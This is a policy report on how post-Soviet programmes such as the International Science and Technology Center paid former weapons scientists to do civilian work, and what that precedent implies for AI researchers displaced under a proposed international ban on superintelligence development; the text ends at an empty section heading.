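# Redirecting displaced weapons scientists as a model for managing AI researchers under a ban

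## Why weapons scientists were paid to stay, and why an AI ban raises the question again

A redirection programme pays people with dangerous expertise to do permitted work instead. The largest so far began after the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, leaving tens of thousands of weapons scientists at institutes that could no longer pay them properly. The United States, the European Community and Japan feared that some would sell their skills to states seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In 1992 they agreed with Russia to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which began operating in Moscow in 1994 and paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. By mid-1998 its projects had involved more than 21,000 scientists and engineers (Alessi and Lehman, 1998, *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*).

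In November 2025 a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published a draft international agreement to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Such an agreement would put some AI researchers out of work, and the draft cites the ISTC as a precedent for dealing with them. How well the precedent fits depends first on the problem the ISTC's founders were trying to solve.

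### Laboratories without money

Under Soviet rule, nearly all money for science came from the central government, and many of the country's best engineers worked for the nuclear and missile ministries. That money began to shrink as early as 1985. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) found that by the mid-1990s many institutes received 25 to 50 per cent of their 1980 budgets and often went months without paying salaries. A mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month. Arzamas-16, a closed city with one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories, reported that its state budget was about a quarter of its level before 1991. Even scientists who kept their jobs had little money for research. At the Ioffe Institute, a physics institute in St Petersburg, the share of spending that went to research and equipment fell from 40–50 per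 cent in 1991 to 5–7 per cent in 1995.

James Baker, the US secretary of state, saw some of this in February 1992, when he toured Chelyabinsk-70, a bomb design laboratory in the Urals that had never before admitted an American. Its deputy director, Vladislav Nikitin, told reporters that scientists there earned 1,300 roubles a month on average and about 1,500 at most. The Los Angeles Times calculated in *Former Soviet Nuclear Lab Seeks U.S. Aid* that the top salary was worth less than $15 at the tourist exchange rate. Stars and Stripes (1992) put weapons scientists' average pay at 1,400 roubles, about 50 per cent above the ordinary Russian wage, though a pound of meat cost 20 roubles. In dollars, their pay was so low that a foreign government could have cheaply outbid the Russian one.

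Estimates of how many people mattered varied widely, mostly because they counted different groups. Robert Gates, the director of central intelligence, told the US Senate in January 1992 that nearly a million former Soviet citizens worked in nuclear weapons production but only one or two thousand could design a weapon (as recounted in the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup*). In November the British government told Parliament that 10,000 to 15,000 scientists had some knowledge of nuclear weapons production, of whom 2,000 to 3,000 had access to the most sensitive information (Hansard, 1992). The ISTC, which also included chemical and biological weapons, estimated that there were 10,000 to 20,000 core researchers and technicians in Russia and another 40,000 to 50,000 people whose knowledge might interest "rogue states", as the National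 Research Council called them when it reproduced the estimates.

Baker told the scientists at Chelyabinsk-70 that "outlaw regimes and terrorists" might try to exploit their situation. He proposed an international clearinghouse in Russia that would sponsor peaceful projects. The laboratory's scientific director, Yevgeny Avrorin, wanted much the same thing. He said paying specialists to do nothing was unacceptable, because they need interesting work as well as money, and he suggested using controlled explosions to make industrial diamonds. Nikitin was more skeptical, saying that nobody had left the institute and that, as far as he knew, nobody had received an offer from abroad. He thought talk of a "brain drain" was starting to give people the idea.

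Others disliked the plan for different reasons. The physicist Sergei Kapitsa called singling out Russian nuclear scientists an expression of distrust, if not an insult. *European and US Proposals for Aiding FSU Science Vie for Support* (Physics Today, 1992) also reported the complaint that the clearinghouse would reward scientists who had gone along with the Soviet system ahead of those who had pursued pure science or opposed the regime. The United States still offered $25 million for an office in Moscow and $10 million for one in Kyiv, out of the $400 million that Congress had set aside in late 1991 to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The European Community pledged another $25 million.

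A redirection programme has a funding state, which pays for it, and a host state, where the scientists live. In 1992 the funding states worried about leakage, the passing of dangerous expertise to a state or group that should not have it, whether by emigration, remote work, teaching or sale. In Russia, the host state, members of parliament worried that foreign staff with diplomatic status would spy, and that foreigners would gain access to sensitive sites and steer Russian science. Their objections held up ratification of the ISTC agreement until President Boris Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in October 1993. The ISTC opened in March 1994 under a temporary protocol.

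### Why people are a separate danger from materials

A government can weigh plutonium, lock it up and recount it regularly, but that does not deal with the people who know how to build weapons. Carrigan (2007) argues in *Learning to build the bomb* that their expertise deserves as much attention as the material, because people with weapons knowledge could make more even if the world completely cut off the supply.

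Some of that knowledge can be written down. Soviet spies stole American blueprints during the Second World War, and a 1960 report on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, later helped Iraqi scientists. The rest is tacit knowledge, a skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues, and that documents do not fully convey. Carrigan's best example comes from Iran, where engineers had the materials and plenty of information about how to build centrifuges. Yet a significant number of the machines went out of balance and, in the words of the head of the country's atomic energy organisation, "turned to powder". The engineers eventually found that the technicians assembling the parts were not wearing fabric gloves, and their bare hands left traces of sweat and skin on them. One drop of sweat is enough to destroy a centrifuge spinning at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions per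 minute.

Someone who had assembled centrifuges before could have fixed this in a minute. Without such a person, the Iranians lost a number of machines and, by Carrigan's estimate, probably weeks of work, but they succeeded. The case therefore supports the fairly modest claim that tacit knowledge saves a weapons programme time and material and, by reducing failed experiments, can also help it stay hidden. A determined state does not always have to buy that knowledge from abroad. Carrigan finds that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for significant work, preferring to send their own scientists abroad for training, and that the feared mass exodus to rogue states never happened. Officials in 1992 could not have known that. Secrecy rules for documents would not have contained tacit knowledge, which people carry in their heads and hands, so paying those people was the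 obvious thing to try.

### What an AI ban would forbid

An AI ban is a national or international legal prohibition on developing AI beyond a set capability or training scale, and it may also cover some research. The most detailed model for this report is the draft in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It describes a coalition led by the United States and China, and measures training scale by the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

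| Scale of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor it |
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds a limit of 10^23 operations for post-training, the further training of an existing model. The limits are low enough to prohibit training another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues use for comparison, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could still use existing models, but any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the coalition monitors.

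Those provisions alone would require few researchers to change what they study, but the draft also limits "restricted research", meaning work that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes better or much cheaper ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across sites outside monitored facilities, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research may continue under supervision and which is banned outright. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish the banned research. The draft keeps application-specific work legal and encourages it, with examples including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks.

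Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their main argument for doing it is that a model's capabilities depend on both the number of operations used in training and the quality of the algorithms, so a cap on operations alone would still allow capabilities to improve through better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. The two thresholds in the draft are a factor of 100 apart, and at that rate a hundredfold fall takes a little over four years (3^4 is 81). A training run that would be illegal on the day of signing could then be repeated, with the same result, at a scale that requires no permission. Inspectors could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would eventually have to police consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider possibly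 infeasible and certainly undesirable.

They also worry that progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the average rate. Another such jump might arrive with little warning. Their other worry is that an approach quite unlike current deep learning might need far less computation from the start, in which case monitoring data centres would achieve little.

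The threefold figure describes years when companies were free to test ideas at ever larger scale. A ban on large runs might slow the search for better algorithms even without any limits on research, which would stretch the four years but not remove the problem unless progress nearly stopped. Another weakness is that the approach assumes people do the research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence substantially by themselves, and they warn that monitoring gets harder the longer capabilities grow before an agreement begins. If a permitted model can do restricted research, keeping track of people covers only part of the risk.

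Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC in a note on precedents for the draft agreement's verification article. They treat it as a precedent for monitoring the employment of people who have done restricted research or closely related work. They also cite it as evidence that incentives can complement penalties in keeping technical experts away from such research, since the agreement may leave them unemployed. The three-sentence passage does not describe how the ISTC operated or what it achieved.

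No AI ban of this kind is in force anywhere. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version of the draft under the same title in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will for a ban did not exist. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Fortune reported in *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In Britain, more than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament asked the government to support a similar bill, and the government answered that a ban was not the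 right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel, as Slashdot noted in *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). In MIRI's staged plan, such channels come well before any negotiated limit on training.

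### Three tools, and a different cause of unemployment

Besides threatening prison, a government that adopted an AI ban could do three things about the people affected. It could keep a registry, an official list of people with specified expertise that lets the authorities check their work or whereabouts. It could offer them other jobs through a redirection programme. It could also impose movement controls, which are legal limits on travel, emigration or work for foreign employers.

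The ISTC supplied only the second of these in full, and it worked in places where the Soviet state had long used the others. Chelyabinsk-70 sat behind a triple barbed-wire fence, families had worked there for generations, and its staff could not travel abroad at all until 1987. The authorities knew who the weapons scientists were and where they lived. An AI redirection programme would first have to find its people, because AI researchers work mostly for private companies and many change employers and countries freely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant know-how is already spread through the private sector.

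The larger difference is that Soviet scientists lost their pay because a state collapsed, while AI researchers would lose their work because a law forbade it, quite possibly while their employers were still able and eager to pay them. The Soviet scientists' profession remained legal, Russia kept its nuclear weapons and many of the people who maintained them, and the foreigners who offered money had not caused the scientists' problems. The government offering AI researchers new jobs would have just abolished their old ones, and some of them would think it had been wrong to do so. Avrorin predicted that all his staff would stay in Russia if the laboratory remained open and found money for challenging projects, but under an AI ban, the most challenging project many researchers know of would be illegal.

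## How the science centres selected, paid and supervised their scientists

The ISTC paid weapons scientists by the project for part of their working time. They remained employees of their institutes and were free to do military work for the rest of the week. Most of those institutes answered to the Russian state, and some were in closed cities, so the funding states could do very little without Russia's agreement.

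### Getting the centre open

In 1991, Germany became the first Western country to propose an international programme for the weapons scientists. It proposed the ISTC with the United States and Russia in February 1992. The European Community then took Germany's place, and Japan joined. The talks slowed in mid-1992 while translators translated the text into all the Community's official languages. Alessi and Lehman consider this fairly brief delay damaging. By the time the four parties signed the agreement in Moscow on 27 November, President Yeltsin and the Russian parliament were in open conflict, partly over cooperation with the West.

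Alessi and Lehman write that parliament refused even to consider the agreement, whereas the National Research Council describes a long debate involving as many as five committees. Opponents were concerned about spying and access to secret sites. They also objected that the centre could earn a "profit" and exchange it on special terms, which they expected to encourage illegal currency dealing, and that the agreement protected Russian intellectual property poorly. The four parties dealt with many of these objections in a statute, a more detailed set of rules that they approved in draft in February 1993. Opponents replied that the parties could later change the statute without asking parliament, and the government promised to consult parliament before any change.

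That compromise failed when Yeltsin dissolved the parliament. On 27 December the four parties signed the temporary protocol that allowed the ISTC to open the following March. While waiting, its future staff had written procedures and developed projects in Moscow offices lent by Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, so the board could approve work for thousands of scientists at its first meeting. Russia's new parliament had still not ratified the agreement in 1998.

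### Who made the decisions

The United States, Russia, Japan and the European Community each had one vote on the ISTC's governing board. The other former Soviet states that joined took turns in an additional seat. An executive director ran the daily work with three deputies, and a committee of scientists chosen by the members advised on the research. Each funding state decided which projects its own money would support, rather than paying into a shared fund.

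The board worked by consensus, which gave Russia the same standing as the funding countries. However, Alessi and Lehman say in a footnote that Russia and the other former Soviet states took no part in decisions on funding individual projects. Russia had little need for a vote at that stage, because no project could reach the board without the consent of the government of the country where the work would take place.

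Russia also supplied the building and support staff, gave up the tax it would have collected on the grants, and covered indirect costs such as the scientists' housing and health care. Alessi and Lehman credit this partnership with much of the ISTC's success. They say its projects continued when other American initiatives stalled, for example during Yeltsin's illnesses. Both had a stake in the centre, Alessi as the board's first American member and Lehman as its chairman. But the National Research Council, which sent an outside committee to 13 institutes, also found that the Foreign Ministry and most institute managers supported the centre. One official at the Ministry of Atomic Energy called it "our only hope". Several institute heads still complained that such programmes let foreigners take Russia's best ideas and scientists.

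### From proposal to contract

One ISTC project at Arzamas-16 aimed to find leaks in gas pipelines with a laser, by comparing how much light was absorbed at two wavelengths. The researchers worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States and hoped that the Russian gas company Gazprom would become a customer. Teams began such projects by writing a proposal that listed the participants' names, specialties and weapons experience.

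Under the ISTC's *Statute* (1994), the proposal also had to set out the expected results, the length of the project, a budget divided into salaries, equipment, materials, travel and overhead, and arrangements for inspection. The institute normally sent it to the Russian government first. If it had not, the ISTC had to forward the proposal within five days of accepting it as complete. If the government had not replied after 30 days, the executive director told the board, but could not submit the project for approval without the government's consent.

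*Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, explains that the Russian government not only approved or rejected projects but also certified that the people listed as senior weapons scientists had dangerous expertise. The US State Department could not check this independently, and it could not approach scientists whom the Russian government kept out of the programme. Four biological weapons institutes under the Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal, although Russia's plans for its biological weapons capability were unclear and their scientists may have been among the most worrying. Host-state consent made the ISTC possible, but it meant that Russia decided which scientists the funding states could reach.

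The proposal then went to the funding states, each of which ran its own review. The American one was the most thorough. By 2001 the State Department and its partners were examining about 1,000 proposals a year from the Moscow centre and its Ukrainian counterpart, in three ways:

- A policy review looked for conflicts with US policy. Reviewers would turn down an institute that was working with Iranian scientists in sensitive areas, for example.
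- A scientific review asked two or three American specialists whether the work was worthwhile and what they knew of the people proposing it. It also checked how many had worked on weapons.
- A proliferation review looked for dual uses, meaning military applications of civilian research. Reviewers rejected a rocket designed to launch several satellites at once because the same technology could launch several warheads.

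In the proliferation review, officials also considered whether a grant might sustain a weapons institute that would otherwise have had to cut back. They could not eliminate this risk, because the scientists they most wanted to reach worked at such institutes.

The United States allowed civilians to work on projects, but in 1996 it required 60 per cent of the staff to have weapons experience. By 2001 its reviewers were recommending that it not be a project's sole funder unless at least half the team were senior weapons scientists, though they would support sharing the cost of other projects. Civilians were useful because they could help weapons scientists work in unfamiliar fields.

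Passing all the reviews did not guarantee funding. Before the Moscow centre's board meeting of March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals, judged that 92 met its criteria, and funded 31. Officials gave priority to projects with many senior weapons scientists and good science, but they might choose a relatively weak project at an institute that particularly worried them. They also tried to fund as many institutes as possible.

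On paper, the board could decide on a proposal about three months after submission. The advisory committee's members had 30 days to return their reviews, the executive director had 45 days from submission to send the proposal to the board or discuss changes, and the board normally had at least 45 days to consider it. In practice, the board usually met only two or three times a year, and the ISTC found in its own 1996 review that the advisory committee could hardly ever meet its deadlines.

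Once the board approved a project, the ISTC and the institute negotiated a contract that set a schedule of work and the conditions for each payment, and banned the transfer of sensitive weapons information. The institute could not make a profit. For overhead such as heating and electricity, it could charge up to 10 per cent of direct costs, not counting equipment and travel. If the institute broke the terms, the ISTC could demand back all the money and equipment it had provided.

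### Paying the scientist, not the institute

The ISTC deposited salaries directly into scientists' personal bank accounts after they had filled in timesheets and the centre had checked their institute's quarterly financial report. By 2001 senior weapons scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average worker earned about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine.

If the money had gone through the institutes, they would probably have used much of it to pay their debts. The National Research Council found that a new contract or grant rarely raised salaries at a Russian institute, because managers used it to pay wages that were months overdue. Taxes would have taken another part. Direct payment let the funding states get money to the scientists they feared someone else might hire. It did not fully protect those scientists' incomes, because a director who wanted to keep pay roughly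 equal could still give an ISTC grant holder less of the institute's other salary money.

The centres also supervised scientists project by project. At least once during each project, specialists and accountants from the centre spent a day at the institute. They interviewed scientists in confidence, compared timesheets with the financial reports, and looked at experiments or prototypes. Most of the specialists were Russian or Ukrainian, and many had worked on Soviet weapons, so they knew the field. An American or other Western partner on the project gave the centre a second opinion, and the US Defense Department audited a sample of projects.

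The inspectors had to give at least 20 days' notice, and they could see only the people, rooms and records connected with the project. They had no right to ask what a scientist did after the grant ended, or on days spent away from the project. For most participants, those days made up most of the year. Of the 6,544 senior scientists who worked on US-funded projects in 2000, nearly half worked on them for 50 days or fewer, and only 207 for 200 days or more. The contracts did not forbid them from working on Russian nuclear weapons the rest of the time.

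ISTC officials did not regard this as a failure. They told the National Research Council that the aim had never been to stop all military research in the former Soviet Union, only to reduce the chance that scientists would sell their knowledge elsewhere. This narrower aim limits the ISTC's usefulness as a model for an AI ban. MIRI's draft treats the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring people's employment, but the ISTC monitored projects and recorded little about participants' other work. A government enforcing an AI ban would need to know about that other work, because the banned research would be illegal at home as well as abroad.

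### What the money came to

The 21,000 scientists and engineers whom the ISTC had supported by mid-1998 worked on 593 projects worth nearly $175 million, or about 35 people per project. Alessi and Lehman give the average project as roughly $320,000 over 30 months. Dividing that among 35 people gives about $300 a month each, before equipment, travel and overhead. (Dividing the total funding by the number of projects gives a slightly lower average of $295,000, a difference that they do not explain.)

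The pay rates suggest how much of the $300 reached the scientists. The ISTC counted 220 days as a full working year, and in 1996 the National Research Council found that grants covered about half of a researcher's time on average. At $21 a day, 110 days come to $2,310 a year, or about $190 a month. This estimate is rough because the rate dates from a few years later and applies to senior scientists, but it fits GAO's finding that most of a project's budget went to salaries. It is also nearly twice a mid-level researcher's ordinary monthly salary of $100. Even 50 days at the ISTC's rate brought in $1,000 or more, as much as an average Russian worker earned in 250 days.

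The programme grew considerably after 1998. The second set of totals below comes from the National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center*, which used information that the ISTC supplied in April 2012. The third comes from the *Fact Sheet*, the ISTC's current summary of its work.

| Period | Projects | Funding | Participants | Funding per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To mid-1998 | 593 | nearly $175 million | 21,000 | about $8,300 |
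| To April 2012 | about 2,760 | over $860 million | about 74,000 | about $11,600 |
| Current fact sheet | over 4,500 | over $1.6 billion | over 80,000 | about $20,000 |

The sums per participant cover a person's whole involvement, which could last several years. They may also be too low, because the ISTC may have counted people again when they joined a second project, in which case the money went to fewer people than the totals suggest. The single-year figures in *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*, an overview by the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, avoid much of this problem. In 2010 the centre awarded $25.5 million to more than 11,000 scientists, or about $2,300 each.

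The 74,000 participants included civilian colleagues and people in other former Soviet states. The programme may therefore have missed many people with dangerous knowledge, even though the total exceeds the ISTC's early estimate of 50,000 to 70,000 such people in Russia.

The fact sheet's totals are harder to interpret. Since 2015, when Russia left and the headquarters moved to Kazakhstan, the ISTC has worked on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks around the world, so not all of its recent projects are for former weapons scientists. But this cannot explain most of the jump in funding, because the fact sheet also lists about $1.5 billion for Russia alone up to 2015. It gives no breakdown, so the $860 million figure, which covers only project spending, is safer for judging the original programme.

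Governments provided nearly all of the money. Of the $283 million that had gone to projects at the ISTC in Moscow by March 2001, the United States supplied 45 per cent, the European Union 35 per cent and Japan 13 per cent, according to GAO. Private companies supplied 2 per cent, though the centre had hoped for much more from them. In 1997 it began a partner programme that let companies such as 3M and Hitachi Chemical sponsor research through the centre, free of Russian tax and with a share of the property rights. Alessi and Lehman thought the programme might eventually replace government subsidies.

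### The sister programmes

The funding states set up three other programmes with overlapping aims. One was nearly a copy of the ISTC, and the other two tried to create lasting jobs.

| Programme | Run by | What it paid for | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTC | Russia and the funding states | Scientists' time on civilian research | Peaceful work for weapons scientists |
| Science and Technology Center in Ukraine | Ukraine and the funding states | Scientists' time on civilian research | Peaceful work for weapons scientists |
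| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention | US Energy Department | Scientists' time on research with commercial potential | Long-term private-sector jobs |
| Nuclear Cities Initiative | US Energy Department | Business training, loans and local projects | New jobs and a smaller weapons complex |

Ukraine wanted its own centre because it was reluctant to join the ISTC, which was based in Moscow. It signed an agreement with the United States, Canada and Sweden in 1993, and the centre's board approved its first 12 projects in December 1995. The centre had fewer weapons scientists to reach than the ISTC, and no scientific advisory committee. The National Research Council worried that the centre's staff, most of whom had little scientific expertise, cared more about teaching Western habits such as competitive funding than about preventing proliferation. Host-state consent could also be slow. By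 May 1996 the state security review had passed 128 of the 346 proposals submitted by Ukrainian scientists. The United States later supplied 72 per cent of the project money, a much larger share than at the ISTC. In January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from the Ukrainian centre, but not from the ISTC, in a memorandum printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026).

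The US Energy Department began Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, originally called the Industrial Partnering Program, in 1994. Like the ISTC, it paid scientists directly, but it looked for technologies that companies could turn into products. In principle, if a project succeeded, a business would take over paying the scientists' wages from the government. The department later claimed to have engaged more than 16,770 scientists, but FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* noted that GAO criticised this count for including people without weapons experience.

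The Nuclear Cities Initiative had the most ambitious design. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), about 760,000 people lived in the ten closed cities that had formed the core of the Soviet nuclear weapons complex, and 122,000 of them worked in the main nuclear enterprises. Russia wanted to shrink the complex and said it needed 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs, enough for a quarter to two-fifths of those workers. Under an agreement of September 1998, the Energy Department started the initiative in three cities, including Sarov (formerly Arzamas-16).

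The programme taught the scientists to write business plans, helped them look for investors, and supported a small-business loan scheme, but did not pay them directly. About half of its early projects paid for things like medical equipment and school exchanges. These did not aim to create jobs for weapons scientists, but officials hoped they would make the cities more attractive to business. The programme could operate only in the municipal parts of each city, where new businesses were meant to grow while the fenced-off weapons areas gradually shrank.

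The Nuclear Cities Initiative had to find work for people in remote towns that existed mainly because of the weapons complex and that foreigners could not enter without permission. An AI ban would probably create few problems of this kind, because many frontier staff (the technical employees of the companies that train the most capable AI models) live in large cities with plenty of other employers.

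## Whether the programmes kept expertise from spreading

The ISTC knew how many scientists it had paid and for how many days, but nobody knew how many of them would otherwise have sold their knowledge. Researchers have therefore measured related things, such as what scientists said they would do, whether they stayed in science, and how many had any weapons knowledge to sell. The evidence that grants helped scientists through the worst years is fairly good, but the evidence that grants kept expertise from spreading is much weaker.

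### What scientists said they would do

After years of Western grants, the PONARS Eurasia policy memo *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* still reported "no evidence that these programs are effective". To look for such evidence, Deborah Yarsike Ball of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes in 2002 and 2003. Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied without success, and 38 per cent had never applied.

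Ball and Gerber (2005) reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* that a fifth of the scientists they surveyed would consider working in a "rogue" state. In a December 2004 lecture, summarised in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball put the share who would consider moving to a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea at 21 per cent. The share was 12 per cent among scientists with Western grants and 25 per cent among the rest. She concluded that "the programs work".

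With about 300 people in each group, a gap of 13 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. The usual margin of error would be about six points either way, or somewhat more if colleagues at the same institute tended to give similar answers. But the gap is only approximate, because the reported percentages are slightly inconsistent. If half the respondents had grants, rates of 12 and 25 per cent would average 18.5 per cent, not the reported 21. The lecture summary does not explain the difference.

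A bigger problem is that the grants were not random, because scientists chose whether to apply and Western reviewers chose among the applicants. A physicist with good English and colleagues in California was more likely to win a grant, and was probably less tempted by a job in North Korea even without one. Ball's partial answer was that scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than scientists with only Russian grants, so the gap does not simply reflect an ability to win grants. It could still reflect closer ties to the West. Unsuccessful applicants would be a better comparison group than people who never applied, because they had also wanted Western money. However, the 25 per cent figure combines the two groups, and the sample included only about 70 unsuccessful applicants.

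The survey also recorded stated intentions, which can differ from what people do. An underpaid chemist might say yes out of frustration and never contact an embassy, and someone with an offer from Tehran would have good reason to say no. The US State Department funded the survey through its ISTC programme to evaluate its own grants. Recipients who knew this may have given the answer they thought would keep them funded.

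Ball and Gerber's survey largely missed the scientists who worried governments most. The Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes, which included the main bomb laboratories, so they surveyed scientists elsewhere whose fields could be relevant to weapons. Respondents who had done weapons-related research were no more or less willing to leave than the others. That is some reason to apply the results to weapons scientists outside the survey, but bomb designers in closed cities had rarer knowledge to sell and were more heavily guarded.

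Some other answers were reassuring for the funding states. Of all respondents, 61 per cent said that Western grants had encouraged Russian scientists to do more non-military work. Older scientists, women, and people in or near Moscow were less willing to go to the four countries. Better wages and more alternative jobs in the capital may explain the Moscow result.

### What $500 could change

The economist Ina Ganguli avoided the selection problem by studying a different set of grants. In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million over two years for scientists in the former Soviet Union. In 1993 his International Science Foundation began giving scientists $500 each, about a year's salary.

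Soros wanted to get the money out quickly, so the foundation used a simple rule instead of peer review. Scientists needed at least three papers published since 1988 in international or leading Soviet journals. They also had to certify that they would spend most of 1993 on their research, had not worked abroad for more than three months in 1992, and had earned no more than $1,000 that year. Everyone who met the publication rule and applied got the money.

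*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) estimates the effect of the $500 grants, which were open only to scientists with at least three qualifying papers. It compares scientists who just met this rule with those who just missed it, since the two groups were probably much alike. The programme supported more than 28,000 scientists. Near the cut-off, a grant more than doubled the number of papers a scientist published and made them significantly more likely to stay in science, and these effects were long-lasting. The results may not hold for the most productive scientists, who were far above the cut-off.

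The effect on emigration was less clear. In an earlier version of the paper, Ganguli (2011) pointed out that $500 might reduce emigration by letting a scientist live at home for another year, or increase it by paying for the journey abroad. She found that the individual grants appeared to reduce emigration only in Moscow, where leaving was easier. In poorer areas, they mainly kept people in science.

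The foundation also gave $1,000 to the research teams of the scientists whose best papers had appeared in the most influential journals. The team grants seem to have made emigration more likely, perhaps because they kept the leading scientists productive enough for foreign employers to want them. Ganguli did not mention emigration in the abstract of the 2017 version, and these results deserve less weight than the ones on publications.

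Emigration is also a poor measure of leakage. According to *International scientific migrations*, Germany, Israel and the United States took about 96 per cent of the people who emigrated from Russian science in both 1992 and 1993. For each researcher who settled abroad, about ten left science for other work at home. Keeping a physicist from moving to Berlin may have helped Russian science, but it did not help stop Iran or North Korea from getting a bomb. In addition, most of the scientists in Ganguli's study were basic researchers, many at the Academy of Sciences, rather than weapons designers.

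Her study is still the best evidence that small sums can change what scientists do when they have almost no other source of money. Weapons scientists were roughly in that position in the ISTC's first years, but most AI researchers under an AI ban would not be, because other employers would want their skills. Ganguli notes that studies in richer countries usually find that grants have little effect, which she attributes partly to the availability of other funding. The rise in publications also means that a grant can keep a scientist's skills in use, which helps a redirection programme only if the permitted work is far enough from the dangerous work.

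### Who received the money

In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audited Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention to check whether it was reaching weapons scientists. This US Energy Department programme looked for products that companies could sell. GAO obtained complete payment records for 97 projects, which had paid 6,453 people. Of these, 3,472 (54 per cent) had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. This group received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to participants.

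The department's guidance required at least 60 per cent of the people on each project to have relevant experience from before 1991, and 58 of the 97 projects fell short. On a $1 million project to develop a particle accelerator, 66 of the 75 people who received money had claimed no weapons experience. Across all 97 projects, 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, so they were 21 at most when the Soviet Union collapsed. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes that GAO interviewed said the money helped them to recruit and keep younger scientists, so it may have been helping weapons institutes to train a new generation.

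Some American officials at Lawrence Livermore defended paying younger people who had never worked for the Soviet state, arguing that scientists can pass weapons expertise on to the next generation. That is a reasonable point about tacit knowledge, but it could justify paying almost anyone at a weapons institute.

Selecting the right people depended heavily on what they said about themselves. When an American laboratory proposed a project, it put each participant in one of three categories:

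- direct experience of developing, producing or testing weapons of mass destruction
- indirect experience with technologies that could be useful in such weapons
- no relevant experience.

Before receiving any money, participants also had to declare whether they had weapons experience and, if so, what kind. Their institute's director and then the ministry in charge of the institute certified the declaration. The Energy Department told GAO that each project went through at least eight stages of review, and sometimes ten, to confirm these backgrounds.

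The ten reviews were of little use if no reviewer had independent information, and the reviewers mostly relied on each other. Senior staff at five American laboratories said they lacked the time or means to check participants' credentials and thought this was mainly the department's job. The department usually checked only the key scientists and a few of their colleagues. The ISTC, which passed on some of the payments, told GAO that it could not verify backgrounds either and relied on the institute's certification. The Russian government refused to give the ISTC résumés, and three American laboratory officials said Russian law prohibited them from asking participants about their past. GAO found no written analysis of participants' weapons backgrounds in any of the project files it examined.

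A project's participants could also change after the department approved it. One proposal to look for new biologically active compounds listed 27 people, but the project eventually paid 152. In a Ukrainian project on straw-fired boilers, only 5 of the 24 people who received money were on the list the department had reviewed.

The declarations could overstate or understate participants' weapons experience. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, explained in The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) that institute managers had an incentive to exaggerate, because projects with more weapons experts were more likely to win approval. Secrecy had the opposite effect. When US defence auditors reported in 2005 that 90 per cent of the participants in one project lacked weapons experience, laboratory officials insisted that the Russians were under orders not to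 discuss it. GAO was unconvinced, because payment records showed that the project leader and others had been free to declare their backgrounds. In another case, an American official was confident that a project on microorganisms supported former biological weapons scientists, but the Russian project leader told GAO that neither he nor his institute had ever worked on such weapons. The department cancelled the project.

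GAO did not choose its projects at random, so the 54 per cent figure may not hold for the whole programme, and it does not apply to the ISTC, which had its own selection rules. But Weiner saw the same problem across the American programmes. Some treated anyone old enough to have worked at a weapons institute in Soviet times as a weapons scientist, and one counted anyone with an advanced degree in biology as a potential biological weapons expert. She estimated that at least half of the programmes' resources went to people with no relevant skills.

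### Whether the scientists found other work

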